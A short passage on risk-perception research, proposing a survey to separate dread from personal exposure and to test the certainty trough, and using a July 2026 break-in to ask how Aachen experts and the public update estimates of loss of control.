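A survey could separate the effects of dread and exposure by asking both groups how controllable each harm is, how many people it could kill at once, how likely it is, and how likely it is to affect them personally. Concern should follow the first two answers if dread matters more, and the last if exposure does. To test the certainty trough, the survey would also need to ask engineers, managers, officials and the public how sure they are of each answer.

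The break-in of July 2026 also provides a natural test, because the Aachen experts had earlier thought loss of control less likely than the public did. If the same experts now gave much higher estimates, the two groups probably disagreed because they relied on different evidence. If the experts read the reports on the break-in and didn't change their estimates, the groups more likely disagree about how much one can infer about an uncontained failure from a contained one.
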